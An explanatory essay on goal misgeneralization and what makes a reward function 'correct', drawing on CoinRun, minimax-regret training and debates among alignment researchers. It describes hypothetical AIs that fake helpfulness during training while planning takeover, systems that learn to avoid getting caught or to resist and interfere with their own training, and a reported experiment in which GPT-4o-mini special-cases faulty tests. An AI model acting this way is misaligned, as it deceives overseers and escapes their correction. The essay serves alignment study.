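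Shah proposes changing the second check. He would still require the reward only to encourage good behaviour on the training distribution, but he would judge the trained policy by whether it behaves well in deployment, whatever the reward function returns there. The +100 reward still passes the first check, but the lava-walking robot now fails the second. He prefers this approach partly because it makes the reward easier for designers to check and is closer to what current methods for getting rewards right can guarantee.

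This position is consistent, and anyone who adopts the weak sense probably has to take it. But it makes the claim about goal misgeneralization rather trivial, because if a function that rewards a robot for destroying itself can be a correct reward, then of course correct rewards do not guarantee correct goals. People who hear that a system failed "even when the specification is correct" will naturally imagine a specification that they could read through without finding a mistake.

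Unlike the CoinRun agent, which acts using only its trained network, Rob uses the reward function to plan his route in the new environment. The weight on lava therefore affects what he does. A weight of +100 would attract him to lava, and −100 would send him around it. If Alice had instead trained a network by reinforcement learning on maps without lava, both weights would have produced the same network, for the same reason that the coin team and the wall team got the same agent. Whether it crossed the lava would have depended on its inductive bias. In the original example, the faulty value causes the failure, so "misspecification" is a good name for it. In the reinforcement-learning version, the faulty value is still in the code but has no effect on the agent's behavior.

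Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a conclusion about Alice as well. They treat the function she wrote as *evidence* of what she wants and ask how likely she would have been to write it if her true weights were $w^*$. Their answer is

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde{\phi}\right),$$

where $\tilde{w}$ are the weights she wrote down, $\tilde{\phi}$ lists how much of each terrain a robot following them would cover on the training map, and $\beta$ expresses how good she is at designing rewards. In other words, Alice is likely to write a function if it leads to behaviour that she likes *on that map*. The lava entry of $\tilde{\phi}$ is zero whatever she writes, so her true weight for lava drops out of the formula. What Rob believes about her attitude to lava after reading her reward function is simply what he believed before, assuming that he started with no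 view about how it relates to her other preferences.

A robot that reasons this way can plan for the worst among the reward functions that Alice might have meant, and in the simulations this generally kept it off the lava. Planning this way also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that would be good for it, such as a much larger pot of gold. The unused values don't count as evidence of what Alice meant, so two functions that lead to similar behaviour in training are treated as equally likely to be the one she meant, regardless of which one she wrote.

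### Rewards that come from people

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tried a more realistic version of the lava example, in which Alice trains a classifier to recognize dirt, grass and the target, and defines her reward on its output. The classifier has to give some output for lava too, and the reward function turns that output into a number. Lava therefore has a reward, but nobody chose it and it is essentially arbitrary. CoinRun is at the other extreme, because one short rule defines its reward. When people give the rewards themselves, states outside training may have no reward at all.

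In 2023, Rohin Shah used a quiz to show how much confusion this causes. He had given it to more than ten full-time alignment researchers a few months earlier. The quiz concerns an AI system that writes pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. A change takes effect only when someone with authority merges it.

In Scenario 1, people describe the features they want, and the system writes pull requests to implement them. Human programmers review each pull request and merge it if it is useful, and the system gets a reward for each merge. During training, the programmers always judge correctly. After deployment, the system builds "human farms" where people are forced to spend all day merging pull requests that only add useless print statements.

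Scenario 2 has the same training, and the programmers again judge correctly, but the system notices during training that it is being trained. It writes useful pull requests to trick people into thinking it is helpful, while already planning to take over the world and build the farms.

Shah asked whether each failure was outer misalignment, inner misalignment or ambiguous. A majority said Scenario 1 was outer misalignment, and almost everyone said Scenario 2 was inner misalignment. These answers are inconsistent. Scenario 2 describes the same failure as Scenario 1, with more information about the system's reasoning, so Scenario 1 can't clearly be outer misalignment if Scenario 2 is clearly inner misalignment.

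The survey was small and informal, and Shah reports that people quickly changed their minds once they discussed it. He suspects they were responding to how he told the stories, because a description of the training process suggests an outer failure, while a description of the system's reasoning, especially deception, suggests an inner one. One reader proposed what they considered a more sensible explanation. They had found Scenario 1 ambiguous but much more likely to be an outer failure, so the extra information in Scenario 2 could reasonably change the answer. Shah doubted that many of the researchers had reasoned this way.

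The confusion has a deeper source in the scenarios themselves. Shah and colleagues distinguish the *ideal objective*, which is what the designers have in mind, from the *design objective*, which they actually use to build the system, and from the *revealed objective*, which best describes what the system does. If outer misalignment is a mismatch between the ideal and design objectives, and inner misalignment is a mismatch between the design and revealed objectives, then one has to know what the design objective was. For the pull-request system there are at least two candidates:

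- How well the pull request provides the desired feature, as evaluated by a human programmer. The useless print statements score badly on this, so the failure is inner misalignment.
- The probability that the human programmer would choose to merge the pull request. Prisoners who have to merge everything give the system an excellent score, so the failure is outer misalignment.

These two rewards are related in the same way as the coin reward and the wall reward. They match on every pull request in training, because the programmers merged exactly the useful ones, but they differ on the farms. The coin team could settle an argument about its reward by opening a file, whereas the people who trained this system have only a list of their programmers' judgments.

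To get a reward for the farms, one must therefore ask what people *would* have said about them, and the answer depends on the circumstances one imagines. A programmer who would have rejected a useless pull request on an ordinary day at the office merges it in the farm, and the training data doesn't determine which response gives the reward. As Shah says, the failure falls into one category or the other once somebody chooses a counterfactual.

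One reader of the quiz said the choice depends on what the feedback is. It could be the way people evaluate pull requests in normal circumstances, which training sampled without covering abnormal ones. Or it could be the physical process in which people react to the system's output and click a button, which the farms exploit successfully. The reader favoured the physical process, and concluded that the reward was ill-defined in both scenarios and that both were therefore mainly failures of reward specification. This conclusion seems premature, because an ill-defined reward is a reason to withhold the verdict, and the conclusion follows only if one has already chosen the physical process as the reward.

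A learned reward model would not remove the difficulty. Shah and colleagues (2022) tell a similar story about a system that learns to get people to click "merge" and eventually steals billions of dollars to bribe them. They offer it as a case of goal misgeneralization, though they think it quite implausible that events would unfold that way. In this version, programmers compare pairs of pull requests, and their comparisons train a reward model that can score any others. The developers could run that model on a useless pull request. If it takes only the code and the request as input, it would presumably return a low score, since its input would not show the bribe. But it could also be as unreliable in an unfamiliar case as Alice's classifier was with lava. And if the model's score conflicted with the bribed programmer's click, the developers would have to decide which was the real reward.

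The weak sense of "correct" avoids these problems. The programmers judged every pull request in training correctly, so the reward was correct and both scenarios are cases of goal misgeneralization. The answer for Scenario 2 would change if good feedback also had to penalize useful work done for bad reasons. For human feedback, this is a strong argument for the weak sense, because that sense depends on judgments people actually made.

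### Whether the unused values matter

In another response to the quiz, a commenter argued that Shah had identified the wrong problem. The commenter wrote that we often do know what the reward would have been in a situation that never came up in training, because we can query the reward function, the reward model or the people who gave the ratings. But that reward cannot have affected the final model, so the commenter called it "silly" to classify the model's failures by it. Shah agreed that this was another good reason to be sceptical of classifying failures by comparing objectives.

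For an agent like the one in CoinRun, the objection is correct. The coin team and the wall team have the same agent, so the difference between their reward functions cannot explain anything about it. In some other systems, the reward for a new situation can affect what the system does next, although it still cannot explain why training produced that system. Rob plans with his reward function. Shah and colleagues' sphere-visiting agent received its past rewards as an input, so it could in principle have detected the penalties for following a bad partner. If a system continues to learn in deployment, new rewards will also change its parameters.

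One reason to care about the unused values of an ordinary reward function is that they record what the designers wrote, and often what they meant. This helps in judging whether the designers made a mistake. The wall team wrote down the wrong goal, and a careful colleague could have caught the error by reading the code before training began, but the coin team's function had no such error to find.

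The unused values also help to predict what will happen if training continues. The coin team could expect a great improvement from adding a few levels with randomly placed coins (2% of the training levels was enough in Langosco and colleagues' experiments). For the wall team, the same levels would only reinforce the wrong goal, because its function would reward the agent for running past the coin to the wall. If the wall team replaced $R_{\text{wall}}$ with $R_{\text{coin}}$ but retrained on the old levels, it would get the same agent again. It therefore has to change both its reward function and its levels, whereas the coin team only has to change its levels. One could also classify failures by which of these changes would have prevented them, but that is a judgment about causes rather than about what the reward function returns.

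The unused values are only as reliable a record of what designers meant as the thought that went into them. The people who trained the CoinRun agent would presumably endorse 10 points for a coin halfway along a level, even if they had never pictured one there, but Alice would not endorse her reward for lava. Both reward functions were written deliberately, and neither of these rewards was ever given in training, but only the value for the coin is evidence of what its designer wanted.

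## A reward that is correct on every possible state

A stricter definition of "correct" requires the reward function to return the right number in every state, including states that training never reaches. Let $S$ be the set of all states of the environment and $A$ the set of actions, and let $R^*$ be a reward function that expresses exactly what the designers want. The function $R$ that they actually wrote is correct in this sense if

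$$R(s,a) = R^*(s,a) \quad \text{for every } s \in S \text{ and } a \in A.$$

Requiring a reward function to equal $R^*$ exactly is slightly too strict, because doubling every reward would break the equality without changing the best behaviour anywhere. A function that differs from $R^*$ only in ways that leave the best behaviour unchanged should also count as correct.

Under this definition, a reward function that fails to penalize lava is incorrect, and so is one with a hidden bonus of 1,000 points, even if no agent finds the bonus. The coin team's function is correct and the wall team's is not, even though both functions produce the same agent.

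Evan Hubinger, the lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, defines outer alignment similarly. He calls a reward function outer aligned if every policy that maximizes expected reward over the whole environment, rather than over the training data, is aligned. Such a policy would result from perfect training on infinite data, so whether a reward function is outer aligned doesn't depend on how the designers actually trained the system.

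The two definitions are close but not equivalent. If $R$ equals $R^*$ everywhere, any policy that is optimal for $R$ is also optimal for what the designers want, so the reward function passes Hubinger's test. But a reward function can pass the test without equaling $R^*$ everywhere. Suppose CoinRun gave 7 points for the coin in some levels and 10 in others, although the designers valued the coin equally in all of them. Some of the rewards would be wrong, but the best policy in every level would still be to get the coin.

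The "infinite data" in Hubinger's limit must include data from every situation that could arise. An endless supply of standard CoinRun levels would not be enough, because an agent that always ran to the end of the level would still be optimal on it. Rohin Shah reads the limit this way and dislikes that anyone arguing that a reward is correct then has to consider every possible situation.

Real training falls short of Hubinger's limit because it leaves out some states and optimizes imperfectly on the rest. Either is enough for goal misgeneralization to occur under a reward function that is correct everywhere.

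### Training that leaves states out

The CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal even though its reward function was correct on every possible state. This shows that leaving states out of training can be enough to cause goal misgeneralization. It is not yet settled how much of the state space training would have had to cover to prevent this.

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents and varied how often the coin appeared in a random place. They counted an agent as incapable if it died or got stuck in a training level, and as misgeneralizing if it missed a randomly placed coin and went on to the end. Random coins in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced misgeneralization, and further randomization reduced it more. They also worked out how often an agent that could not see the coin would miss it. Even the agents that had trained only with the coin at the end missed it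 less often than that, so they were not completely indifferent to it. (In the invisible-coin test that Shah and colleagues ran with a different algorithm, there was almost no such difference.)

Shah and colleagues varied how far the coin moved instead of how often. They placed the coin at random within a stretch at the right-hand end of the level, and made this stretch longer from one version to the next. An agent trained with coins in the rightmost 20% of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in the level, even though its training was far from covering every state. Evidently, training only had to include some situations in which the coin and the end wall were in different places.

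A correct reward did not prevent goal misgeneralization in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and when they moved the cheese, the agent went to the corner anyway. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner, and enlarged the region from size 1 to size 16. As the region grew, the agent got better at finding cheese placed anywhere in the maze, but it kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. They found this somewhat surprising, because going to the corner no longer worked reliably even in training.

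A possible explanation is that a looser proxy replaced the original one. If the cheese is always somewhere in the upper right part of the maze, an agent can earn full reward by going there and then looking for cheese. Enlarging the region rules out this proxy but permits a similar one, until the region fills the maze. The CoinRun agents could have learned something similar, such as running to the last fifth of the level before paying attention to coins, but they did not. Both games had correct rewards and incomplete coverage, so the difference presumably comes from what was easier for each agent to learn.

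The agent can bring about the missing states itself, as in *Monster Gridworld*, a game that Shah and colleagues designed. The agent moves around a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. It gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point if a monster catches it without a shield. If it is carrying a shield, the monster and the shield both disappear instead. Shields earn nothing by themselves. The best policy is to concentrate on shields while there are monsters on the grid and on apples once the monsters are gone.

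Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, for at least 3 billion steps in total, and tested them all on 200-step episodes. Monsters are almost always present for the first 25 steps, but after that a trained agent has often destroyed them all. Agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields they no longer needed, and ended up with fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes, and once the monsters were gone they picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random. All three groups had the same reward function, and longer training episodes alone were enough to stop the unnecessary shield collecting.

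The rewards the agents received were enough to show that shields are worthless in themselves, since the agents got points for eating apples and never for picking up a shield. But the training algorithm does not infer the reward function from those rewards. It makes actions more likely if they led to more reward, and picking up a shield did, because it prevented a loss a few steps later. The agents learned a behaviour somewhere between always preferring shields and preferring them only when monsters were present.

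### Rare levels and imperfect optimization

Even if training includes every kind of situation, those that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal may be rare. An agent that pursues the proxy then loses little reward on average, as with near-ties between goals. If the coin is away from the end in 2% of levels, an agent that ignores it loses an average of at most 0.2 of the 10 points available per level. In Langosco and colleagues' experiment, a loss of this size was usually enough for training to correct the agent, but that is not guaranteed.

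Perfect optimization would remove a deficit of any size. Let $p(\ell)$ be the probability that training uses level $\ell$, and $V_\pi(\ell)$ the expected reward of policy $\pi$ in that level. The average that training tries to maximize is

$$\sum_\ell p(\ell)\, V_\pi(\ell).$$

If the agent can observe which level it is in, its behaviour in one level does not restrict its behaviour in another. The sum therefore reaches its maximum only when $V_\pi(\ell)$ is as large as possible in every level with $p(\ell) > 0$. A policy that ignored a misplaced coin in one level out of a million would be slightly suboptimal. So if training covers every level and the reward is correct, any misgeneralization must be due to imperfect optimization.

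*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* gives a theorem about imperfect optimization with a true goal and a proxy goal, whose scores are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In most training levels, every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. In a fraction $\alpha$ of training levels, and a larger fraction $\beta$ of deployment levels, some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than $C$ short of the best true score. Optimization is imperfect, so training may return any policy whose average score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. The theorem states that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, at least one of these policies is optimal for the proxy in deployment and falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best true score there.

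The proof constructs such a policy. It pursues the proxy in every level and loses more than $C$ wherever the two goals conflict. In training, it loses nothing in the ordinary levels and at most 1 in the distinguishing levels, since scores run from 0 to 1. The distinguishing levels are a fraction $\alpha$ of the training levels, so its average training loss is at most $\alpha$, which is no more than $\varepsilon$. In deployment it loses more than $C$ in a fraction $\beta$ of levels. With CoinRun's numbers, an agent could be within 2% of the best score in training and lose nearly everything in a test where every coin is out of its way.

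This theorem does not model inductive bias, so it shows that such a policy is available to imperfect training, not that training will find it. The paper's experiments address that question in three grid-world games. In the first, a mouse has to reach cheese that is usually in the top left corner of a maze. In the second, it has to reach cheese that is usually on a dish, and in the third, it has to collect keys and open chests with them. The experiments varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten, with 0% and 100% for comparison. Ordinary training, on levels drawn at random from a fixed distribution, led to misgeneralization in the corner and key games until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the total. In the dish game, about 1% was enough to prevent it.

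Langosco and colleagues' figure of 2% is therefore not a general threshold. It may not be the minimum even for CoinRun, because they tested no smaller nonzero share.

The dish game illustrates how the threshold rises when the proxy is more conspicuous. The cheese and the dish are equally difficult to reach, but the network receives its view of the maze as a stack of grids, and six of these mark the dish while only one marks the cheese. When the experimenters used a single grid for each, ordinary training was fairly robust even with very few distinguishing levels. Adding grids for the dish made misgeneralization much more likely, even though the reward function and the levels stayed the same.

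More training helps a little. When one in a thousand levels in the dish game was a distinguishing level, agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing as training continued past the usual 200 million steps. This is expected if longer training reduces $\varepsilon$. But when distinguishing levels were even rarer, ordinary training still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most of the alternative methods did after 200 million.

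### Training on the levels with the largest shortfall

Those alternative methods use a quantity called *regret*, the difference between the best possible expected reward in a level and what the agent's policy earns there:

$$G_\pi(\ell) = \max_{\pi'} V_{\pi'}(\ell) - V_\pi(\ell).$$

An agent that ignores a misplaced coin has a large regret in that level, however rare the level is. Suppose training minimizes the largest regret across all levels. Assuming again that the agent can see which level it is in, some policy is optimal in every level, so the minimum is zero. Training that comes within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum returns a policy with a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in each level, and therefore at most $\varepsilon$ on average over any mixture of levels. This is the other main theorem of *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, which also proves the converse, that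 this kind of training could return any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best on every possible mixture.

If the agent cannot tell some levels apart, there may be no single policy that is optimal in all of them. The guarantee is then weaker, and it can be of little use if the hardest levels have much more unavoidable regret than the levels in deployment.

Actual training methods can only approximate this procedure. One method in the paper stores levels where the current agent's estimated regret is high and trains on those. A more advanced method also creates new levels by slightly changing the stored ones. In the corner game, all of these methods avoided misgeneralization when 1% of the levels were distinguishing levels, while ordinary training failed. When the advanced method could calculate the best possible score exactly, it avoided misgeneralization in all three games at every nonzero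 share of distinguishing levels, down to one in 100,000.

In the key game, the advanced method did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate regret from the best score from any earlier attempt. High scores in that game's distinguishing levels are hard to reach by chance, so the method underestimated how much better the agent could have done. In the corner game, some agents that did well in general still failed at certain positions when the experimenters moved the cheese among 122 squares of one fixed maze. No method can store distinguishing levels that never arise, but a version of the advanced method that could move the cheese at random succeeded even when the original training levels contained none.

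These methods select levels for high regret instead of low scores, and the difference matters. The paper also reports training on whichever levels produced the lowest scores. About 80% of the stored levels in the corner game were then mazes in which the mouse could not reach the cheese. The resulting agents failed even in ordinary levels.

These methods assume that the reward is reliable in the distinguishing levels, so the stricter definition of "correct" is useful here. If the wall team used one of them, an agent that ran past the coin to the wall would have no regret under $R_{\text{wall}}$, so the method would not prioritize levels with misplaced coins. The coin team's reward has correct values in those levels, and these would begin to affect the agent as soon as training reached the relevant states. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* concedes that real reward functions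 may well be wrong in such rare cases, since designers are unlikely to have thought about them.

### Optimal behaviour from every state

If training covers everything and optimizes completely, no goal misgeneralization is left in the agent's behaviour. "Completely" here means that the policy does as well as possible from every state, not just from the usual starting positions:

$$V_\pi(s) = \max_{\pi'} V_{\pi'}(s) \quad \text{for every } s \in S.$$

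Since $R$ is correct everywhere, this value measures what the designers actually want. The agent then achieves the intended goal as well as any policy could, whatever states deployment starts from. It may still score badly in an impossible level, such as a maze with the cheese walled off, but so would every other agent. Shah and colleagues' definition requires behaviour that is inconsistent with the intended goal in a situation where the system could achieve it, and this agent never behaves that way.

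The condition must cover every state because an agent can act optimally from its usual starting position without knowing what to do elsewhere. A CoinRun agent that always picks up the coin on its way never ends up to the right of a missed coin, so its average reward in training is the same whether or not it would turn back for one. If a tester placed it to the right of the coin, it might run on to the wall.

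This result is close to a tautology, and no reasonably complex training process satisfies its conditions. Each maze in the corner game has 169 squares that can be open or blocked, which allows about $7 \times 10^{50}$ arrangements of walls, not counting the positions of the mouse and the cheese, while the agents trained for only 200 million steps. Training can "cover" such an environment only in the sense that every level has some chance of appearing. The agent's behavior in levels it never saw still depends on how the network generalizes, and hence on its inductive bias. So a correct reward function rules out misgeneralization only in an idealized limit. That limit is still useful because it shows that a failure under a reward that is correct everywhere must come from the choice of training situations or from the optimization.

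### States that the reward function does not cover

"Every state" means every state of a particular environment. CoinRun's reward function can score any position in CoinRun, but it does not apply to a different game, let alone to a robot that collects coins in the street. The theorem about regret has the same limit. Its guarantee holds under any change in how often the levels occur, but not in situations outside the set of levels.

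Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find yellow lines in mazes, then tested it with a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The reward function can be correct on every state of the training mazes and still not determine which object the agent should have chosen, because neither is a yellow line. Langosco and colleagues therefore count the agent's choice as goal misgeneralization if the agent is meant to collect lines and not gems. Whether the designers want that has to be specified separately, because it can't be inferred from the reward function.

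Under the stricter definition, if $S$ contains only the states of the training environment, a reward function can be correct on all of them, but the agent may still misbehave in situations where the function is undefined. If $S$ contains every situation that a deployed system could encounter, the function must be defined and correct in all of them, and it is hard to think of one for a complex task that meets this standard. Shah and colleagues point out that many features of the world stay fixed throughout training, such as the absence of a pandemic or a major war, and that designers cannot easily anticipate which ones will change. A reward function that ignores a fixed feature may give the right number in every state its designers considered, and the wrong one when the feature changes.

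The stricter definition is therefore most useful for games and simulations, where someone can list what a state consists of. In these environments, the claim about goal misgeneralization is clear and well supported.

### Rewards that continue after deployment

In the cases so far, the agent stopped learning before it was tested. If it keeps receiving correct rewards in deployment, those rewards apply to the new situations, and training can use them to change its behaviour. Ngo expects very capable systems to keep learning in this way. A CoinRun agent that kept training on levels with misplaced coins would probably soon learn to collect them.

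However, a reward arrives after the action that earns it, so the agent has to miss some coins before low rewards can have any effect. In *Tree Gridworld*, another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent that never stopped learning cut down all the trees in most copies of the game before it learned to leave some standing. If an agent makes a mistake $k$ times before training corrects it, and each mistake does harm $L$, the total harm is $kL$. A correct reward function does not by itself make $k$ or $L$ small.

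Ngo describes two possibilities for $k$. A capable system might learn so quickly from feedback that a few penalties would change its goals. Or its goals might be very resistant to feedback, even if it learns other things quickly. After a penalty for some misbehaviour, such a system might learn only that people tend to notice that kind of misbehaviour, and keep the goal that led to it. Ngo compares this to people, who learn quickly but often keep deeply ingrained desires despite much discouragement. A commenter on his post was more pessimistic, and expected that a system that did not want to change would interfere with its own training so that rewards no longer had any effect.

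For $L$, Ngo draws on alignment researcher Paul Christiano's distinction between low-stakes and high-stakes settings. In a low-stakes setting, a system can cause a catastrophe only by misbehaving over many steps, so there is time for feedback to correct it. In a high-stakes setting, it could start one within a few steps, for instance by quickly disabling human control over its training. Ngo calls a failure an "online" outer alignment failure when the stakes are low and better feedback during deployment could have changed the system's goals in time. If the reward is already correct on every state, feedback cannot be made more accurate, so any catastrophe must occur either because the goals were too resistant to change or because the system could do too much damage before the reward took effect.

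## Whether a correct reward must judge the agent's reasons

A reward function that takes only a state and an action must give the same reward to any two agents that do the same thing in the same state. One CoinRun agent may run right because it has detected the coin, and another because it always heads for the end wall, but both get 10 points. On a stricter view, a correct reward would distinguish them. The reward function would then need a third input, $z$, for the agent's internal activity, such as the numbers its network computes while choosing an action. $R(s,a,z)$ could then return 10 for the first agent and zero for the second.

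### Two meanings of good feedback

When Rohin Shah discussed his quiz about pull requests, he considered classifying failures by asking whether the feedback on the actual training data was bad. If it was, the failure is outer misalignment. If the feedback was good but the system generalized badly, the failure is inner misalignment. He pointed out that the answer depends on what "good feedback" means, and gave two possible meanings:

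- Good feedback rewards good outputs and does not reward bad ones.
- Good feedback rewards good outputs that the system chose for the right reasons. It does not reward bad outputs, or good outputs that the system chose for bad reasons.

Under the first meaning, both pull-request scenarios are failures of generalization. Under the second, the programmers gave bad feedback every time they rewarded the system that wrote useful code to trick people, and the scenario that doesn't state the system's reasons is ambiguous.

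The second meaning also changes the diagnosis of CoinRun. If the agent was heading for the wall all along, every 10 points it received for touching the coin rewarded the right action done for the wrong reason. The standard example of goal misgeneralization then becomes an example of bad feedback, even though the code, levels and agent are unchanged. Shah calls CoinRun a clear case of goal misgeneralization, which fits only the first meaning.

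The choice of meaning affects how designers divide their work. Shah suggests they first decide what good feedback is, then build a process that provides it, then look for new situations where the system would still behave badly. Under the second meaning, examining a system's cognition for signs of deception is part of providing good feedback, though researchers traditionally treat it as part of inner alignment.

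### Rewards that depend only on behaviour

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, replied in the same discussion that the distinction between outer and inner misalignment is useful as long as rewards depend only on external behaviour. He counted both pull-request scenarios as inner misalignment, because nobody can point to a moment in training when the system got a reward for behaviour contrary to the programmers' intention. A reward that meets this condition is correct in the weak sense. Byrnes thinks the words "outer" and "inner" stop being meaningful if rewards also depend on the system's thoughts or motivations.

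He called rewards that depend only on behaviour "almost definitely a terrible plan". Byrnes (2025), in *"Behaviorist" RL Reward Functions Lead to Scheming*, argues that a learning system cannot distinguish a penalty for lying and stealing from a penalty for getting caught. He expects a sufficiently powerful system to learn to avoid getting caught, and to look for chances to misbehave unseen. He thinks setting traps and punishing the system for falling into them would not remove this motive, because the system could learn to recognize traps. He compares it to a prisoner who is punished for each of several escape attempts, but who will still walk out if a riot later leaves the guards dead and the front door open.

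Byrnes's argument covers two situations. In the first, overseers catch every violation in training. A system that breaks the rules only when it can get away with it then behaves identically to one that never breaks them, provided it judges its chances well. Both systems earn the same correct rewards, so the rewards do not favour the honest one. In the second situation, overseers miss some violations. The rule-breaking system can then earn more than the honest one, but some of its rewards are for bad behaviour and so are incorrect even in the weak sense. Byrnes relies mainly on this second situation because he thinks perfect detection is impossible, so his prediction is largely about faulty rewards. He concedes that the argument is not airtight, because reinforcement learning does not generally find the highest-scoring policy.

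Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes several motives that could produce almost equally successful behaviour in training. An AI might seek influence through deployment, seek something that this influence would bring about, or have a patchwork of other motives that happen to lead to the same behaviour. Which kind emerges then depends on other properties of the motives, which the post calls "implicit priors". These priors play the same role as inductive bias in CoinRun.

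Shah replied to Byrnes that outer and inner failures can still be distinguished when rewards depend on internal activity, if good feedback means rewarding the right action for the right reason. But he doubted that the distinction would be much use for classifying failures, because most real cases would be mixed, and somebody would have to decide how many pieces of bad feedback make a failure count as outer.

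One of Ngo's definitions counts a failure as outer misalignment if incorrect training rewards were its main cause. When he wrote it in 2022, rewards depended only on behaviour, but there were speculative proposals to make them depend on a network's *activations*, the numbers that its units compute. He expected the boundary between inner and outer misalignment to move, because if those proposals worked, researchers could blame more and more failures on a reward that did not penalize the right activations. He considered this "a feature of my definition, not a bug", because turning an inner failure into a more legible outer one is a step towards fixing it.

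That is a good reason for engineers to welcome the change, but the change creates a problem for anyone asking whether a past failure happened under a correct reward. The answer could shift whenever researchers find a better way to read activations, even years after the training run.

### Honest answers with suspicious reasoning

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner, 2025) reports the most direct experiment on rewarding the right output for the wrong reason. Azarbal and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, programming problems whose test cases always included an incorrect one. For example, one problem asked for the smallest of three numbers, but a test gave 20 as the answer for 10, 20 and 0. To pass every test, the model had to write code that treated the incorrect test's input as a special case, which the researchers counted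 as a hack.

Azarbal and colleagues first had the model write solutions under an instruction to pass the tests even if that required special-casing. It hacked 28% of the time. To remove the hacks, they sampled ten solutions at a time, selected honest ones with help from a language model judge, and inspected the results by hand. Azarbal caught two or three hacks that the judge had missed, and 146 solutions remained. The team then trained the model on those solutions without the instruction. They call this *re-contextualization* because the model learns to respond to a neutral prompt with text it wrote under a different one.

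The trained model hacked significantly more often on new problems of the same kind than it had before training. A control model, trained with the instruction left in, hacked less often.

The code in the training data was honest, but the model's reasoning before it was often suspicious. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the reasoning traces, stated an intention to pass the tests in 32%, and noticed that a test was wrong in 20%. On the smallest-number problem, it considered building a workaround for the faulty test and then wrote the correct function. Azarbal and colleagues conclude that training on this reasoning made the model more likely to hack. Alex Turner, who had suggested the experiment, connects this result to his view that rewards reinforce whatever computations led to them, including ones the designers would not have wanted.

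Azarbal and colleagues also considered *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up traits from another model's text even if the text seems unrelated to them. Researchers expect this mostly when both models have the same base, so the team trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions. Hacking increased in GPT-4o but decreased in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked a lot to begin with. In every case, re-contextualized training led to more hacking than training with the instruction left in. So subliminal learning cannot be the whole explanation, though it may have contributed in GPT-4o-mini, where the effect was strongest.

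A calculation with invented numbers shows how training on honest answers could have this result. Suppose the model considers hacking in 60 of every 100 solutions with the instruction and in 10 of every 100 without it. It hacks in 40% of the solutions where it considers hacking and in none of the others.

| | With the instruction | Without the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions that consider hacking | 60 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
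| Hacks | 24 | 4 |
| Honest solutions | 76 | 96 |
| Honest solutions that consider hacking | 36 of 76 (47%) | 6 of 96 (6%) |

Re-contextualized training uses the honest solutions from the first column to teach the model what to do without the instruction. If the model learns to consider hacking 47% of the time instead of 10%, and still hacks in 40% of those cases, its hacking rate rises from 4% to 19%. If another model already considered hacking 80% of the time, the same data would reduce its hacking rate from 32% to 19%, which would explain the results for the GPT-4.1 models. The training data also contain many examples of considering a hack and then not doing it, which should lower the 40% figure. In GPT-4o-mini, this effect was evidently too weak to prevent the increase.

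The second column applies to ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the model would write its own solutions without the instruction and get a reward for the honest ones. The model considers hacking in only 6% of the honest solutions, compared with 10% of all its solutions, so rewarding correct outputs would also discourage reasoning about hacking. Azarbal and colleagues instead used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate the texts in its training data, and they generated those texts with a prompt that encouraged hacking. They say that re-contextualization is almost certainly not why leading models hack.

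Their experiment shows that labeling final answers correctly is not enough to prevent an unwanted tendency if the training texts convey it in another form. It does not settle whether the same can happen in reinforcement learning when outputs are rewarded correctly. One commenter suggested that training could reward habits that help with honest work, such as thinking about how others will evaluate it or backtracking when an approach fails, and that these habits could make hacking more likely on other tasks.

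The experiment is also not quite a case of goal misgeneralization, as Azarbal and colleagues acknowledge, because the training and test problems came from the same distribution. Goal misgeneralization requires a difference in the situations the model faces. A commenter objected that there was a shift because the training data excluded hacks and the test did not, but that is a difference in the model's responses.

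A more serious difficulty is that the suspicious reasoning was visible in the text. The labels were perfect for the code, but if the designers also objected to a model writing that it might work around a faulty test, then some of the 146 examples should have failed, and the feedback was bad by Byrnes's criterion. The experiment is therefore evidence about rewarding one part of a model's output while ignoring another, but not about an agent whose outward behaviour is faultless and whose reasons are hidden.

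Azarbal and colleagues confirmed the effect only on these coding problems and a multiple-choice version of them. They have not reported what happens if the model trains on the code without the reasoning, which two commenters thought would remove most or all of the effect. Azarbal agreed that this would be a valuable test. One of the commenters also asked how many training runs they had done. *Steering RL Training*, which did use reinforcement learning on coding tasks, found that multiple runs were critical for judging which measures against hacking work. It also found that penalizing suspected hacks reduced hacking more than screening them out of training.

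### Rewards that read a model's internal activity

To reward hidden reasons, designers would need to detect them. The usual tool is a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts some property of a model's behaviour from its activations. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) argue that probes can reward good internal processes as well as good outputs. They had a small language model write five replies to each of many toxic comments, used a probe to pick the least and most toxic replies, and trained the model to prefer the less toxic one. The share of toxic replies in a test fell from 23% to 14%. Using an ordinary classifier that read only the text instead reduced it to 11%.

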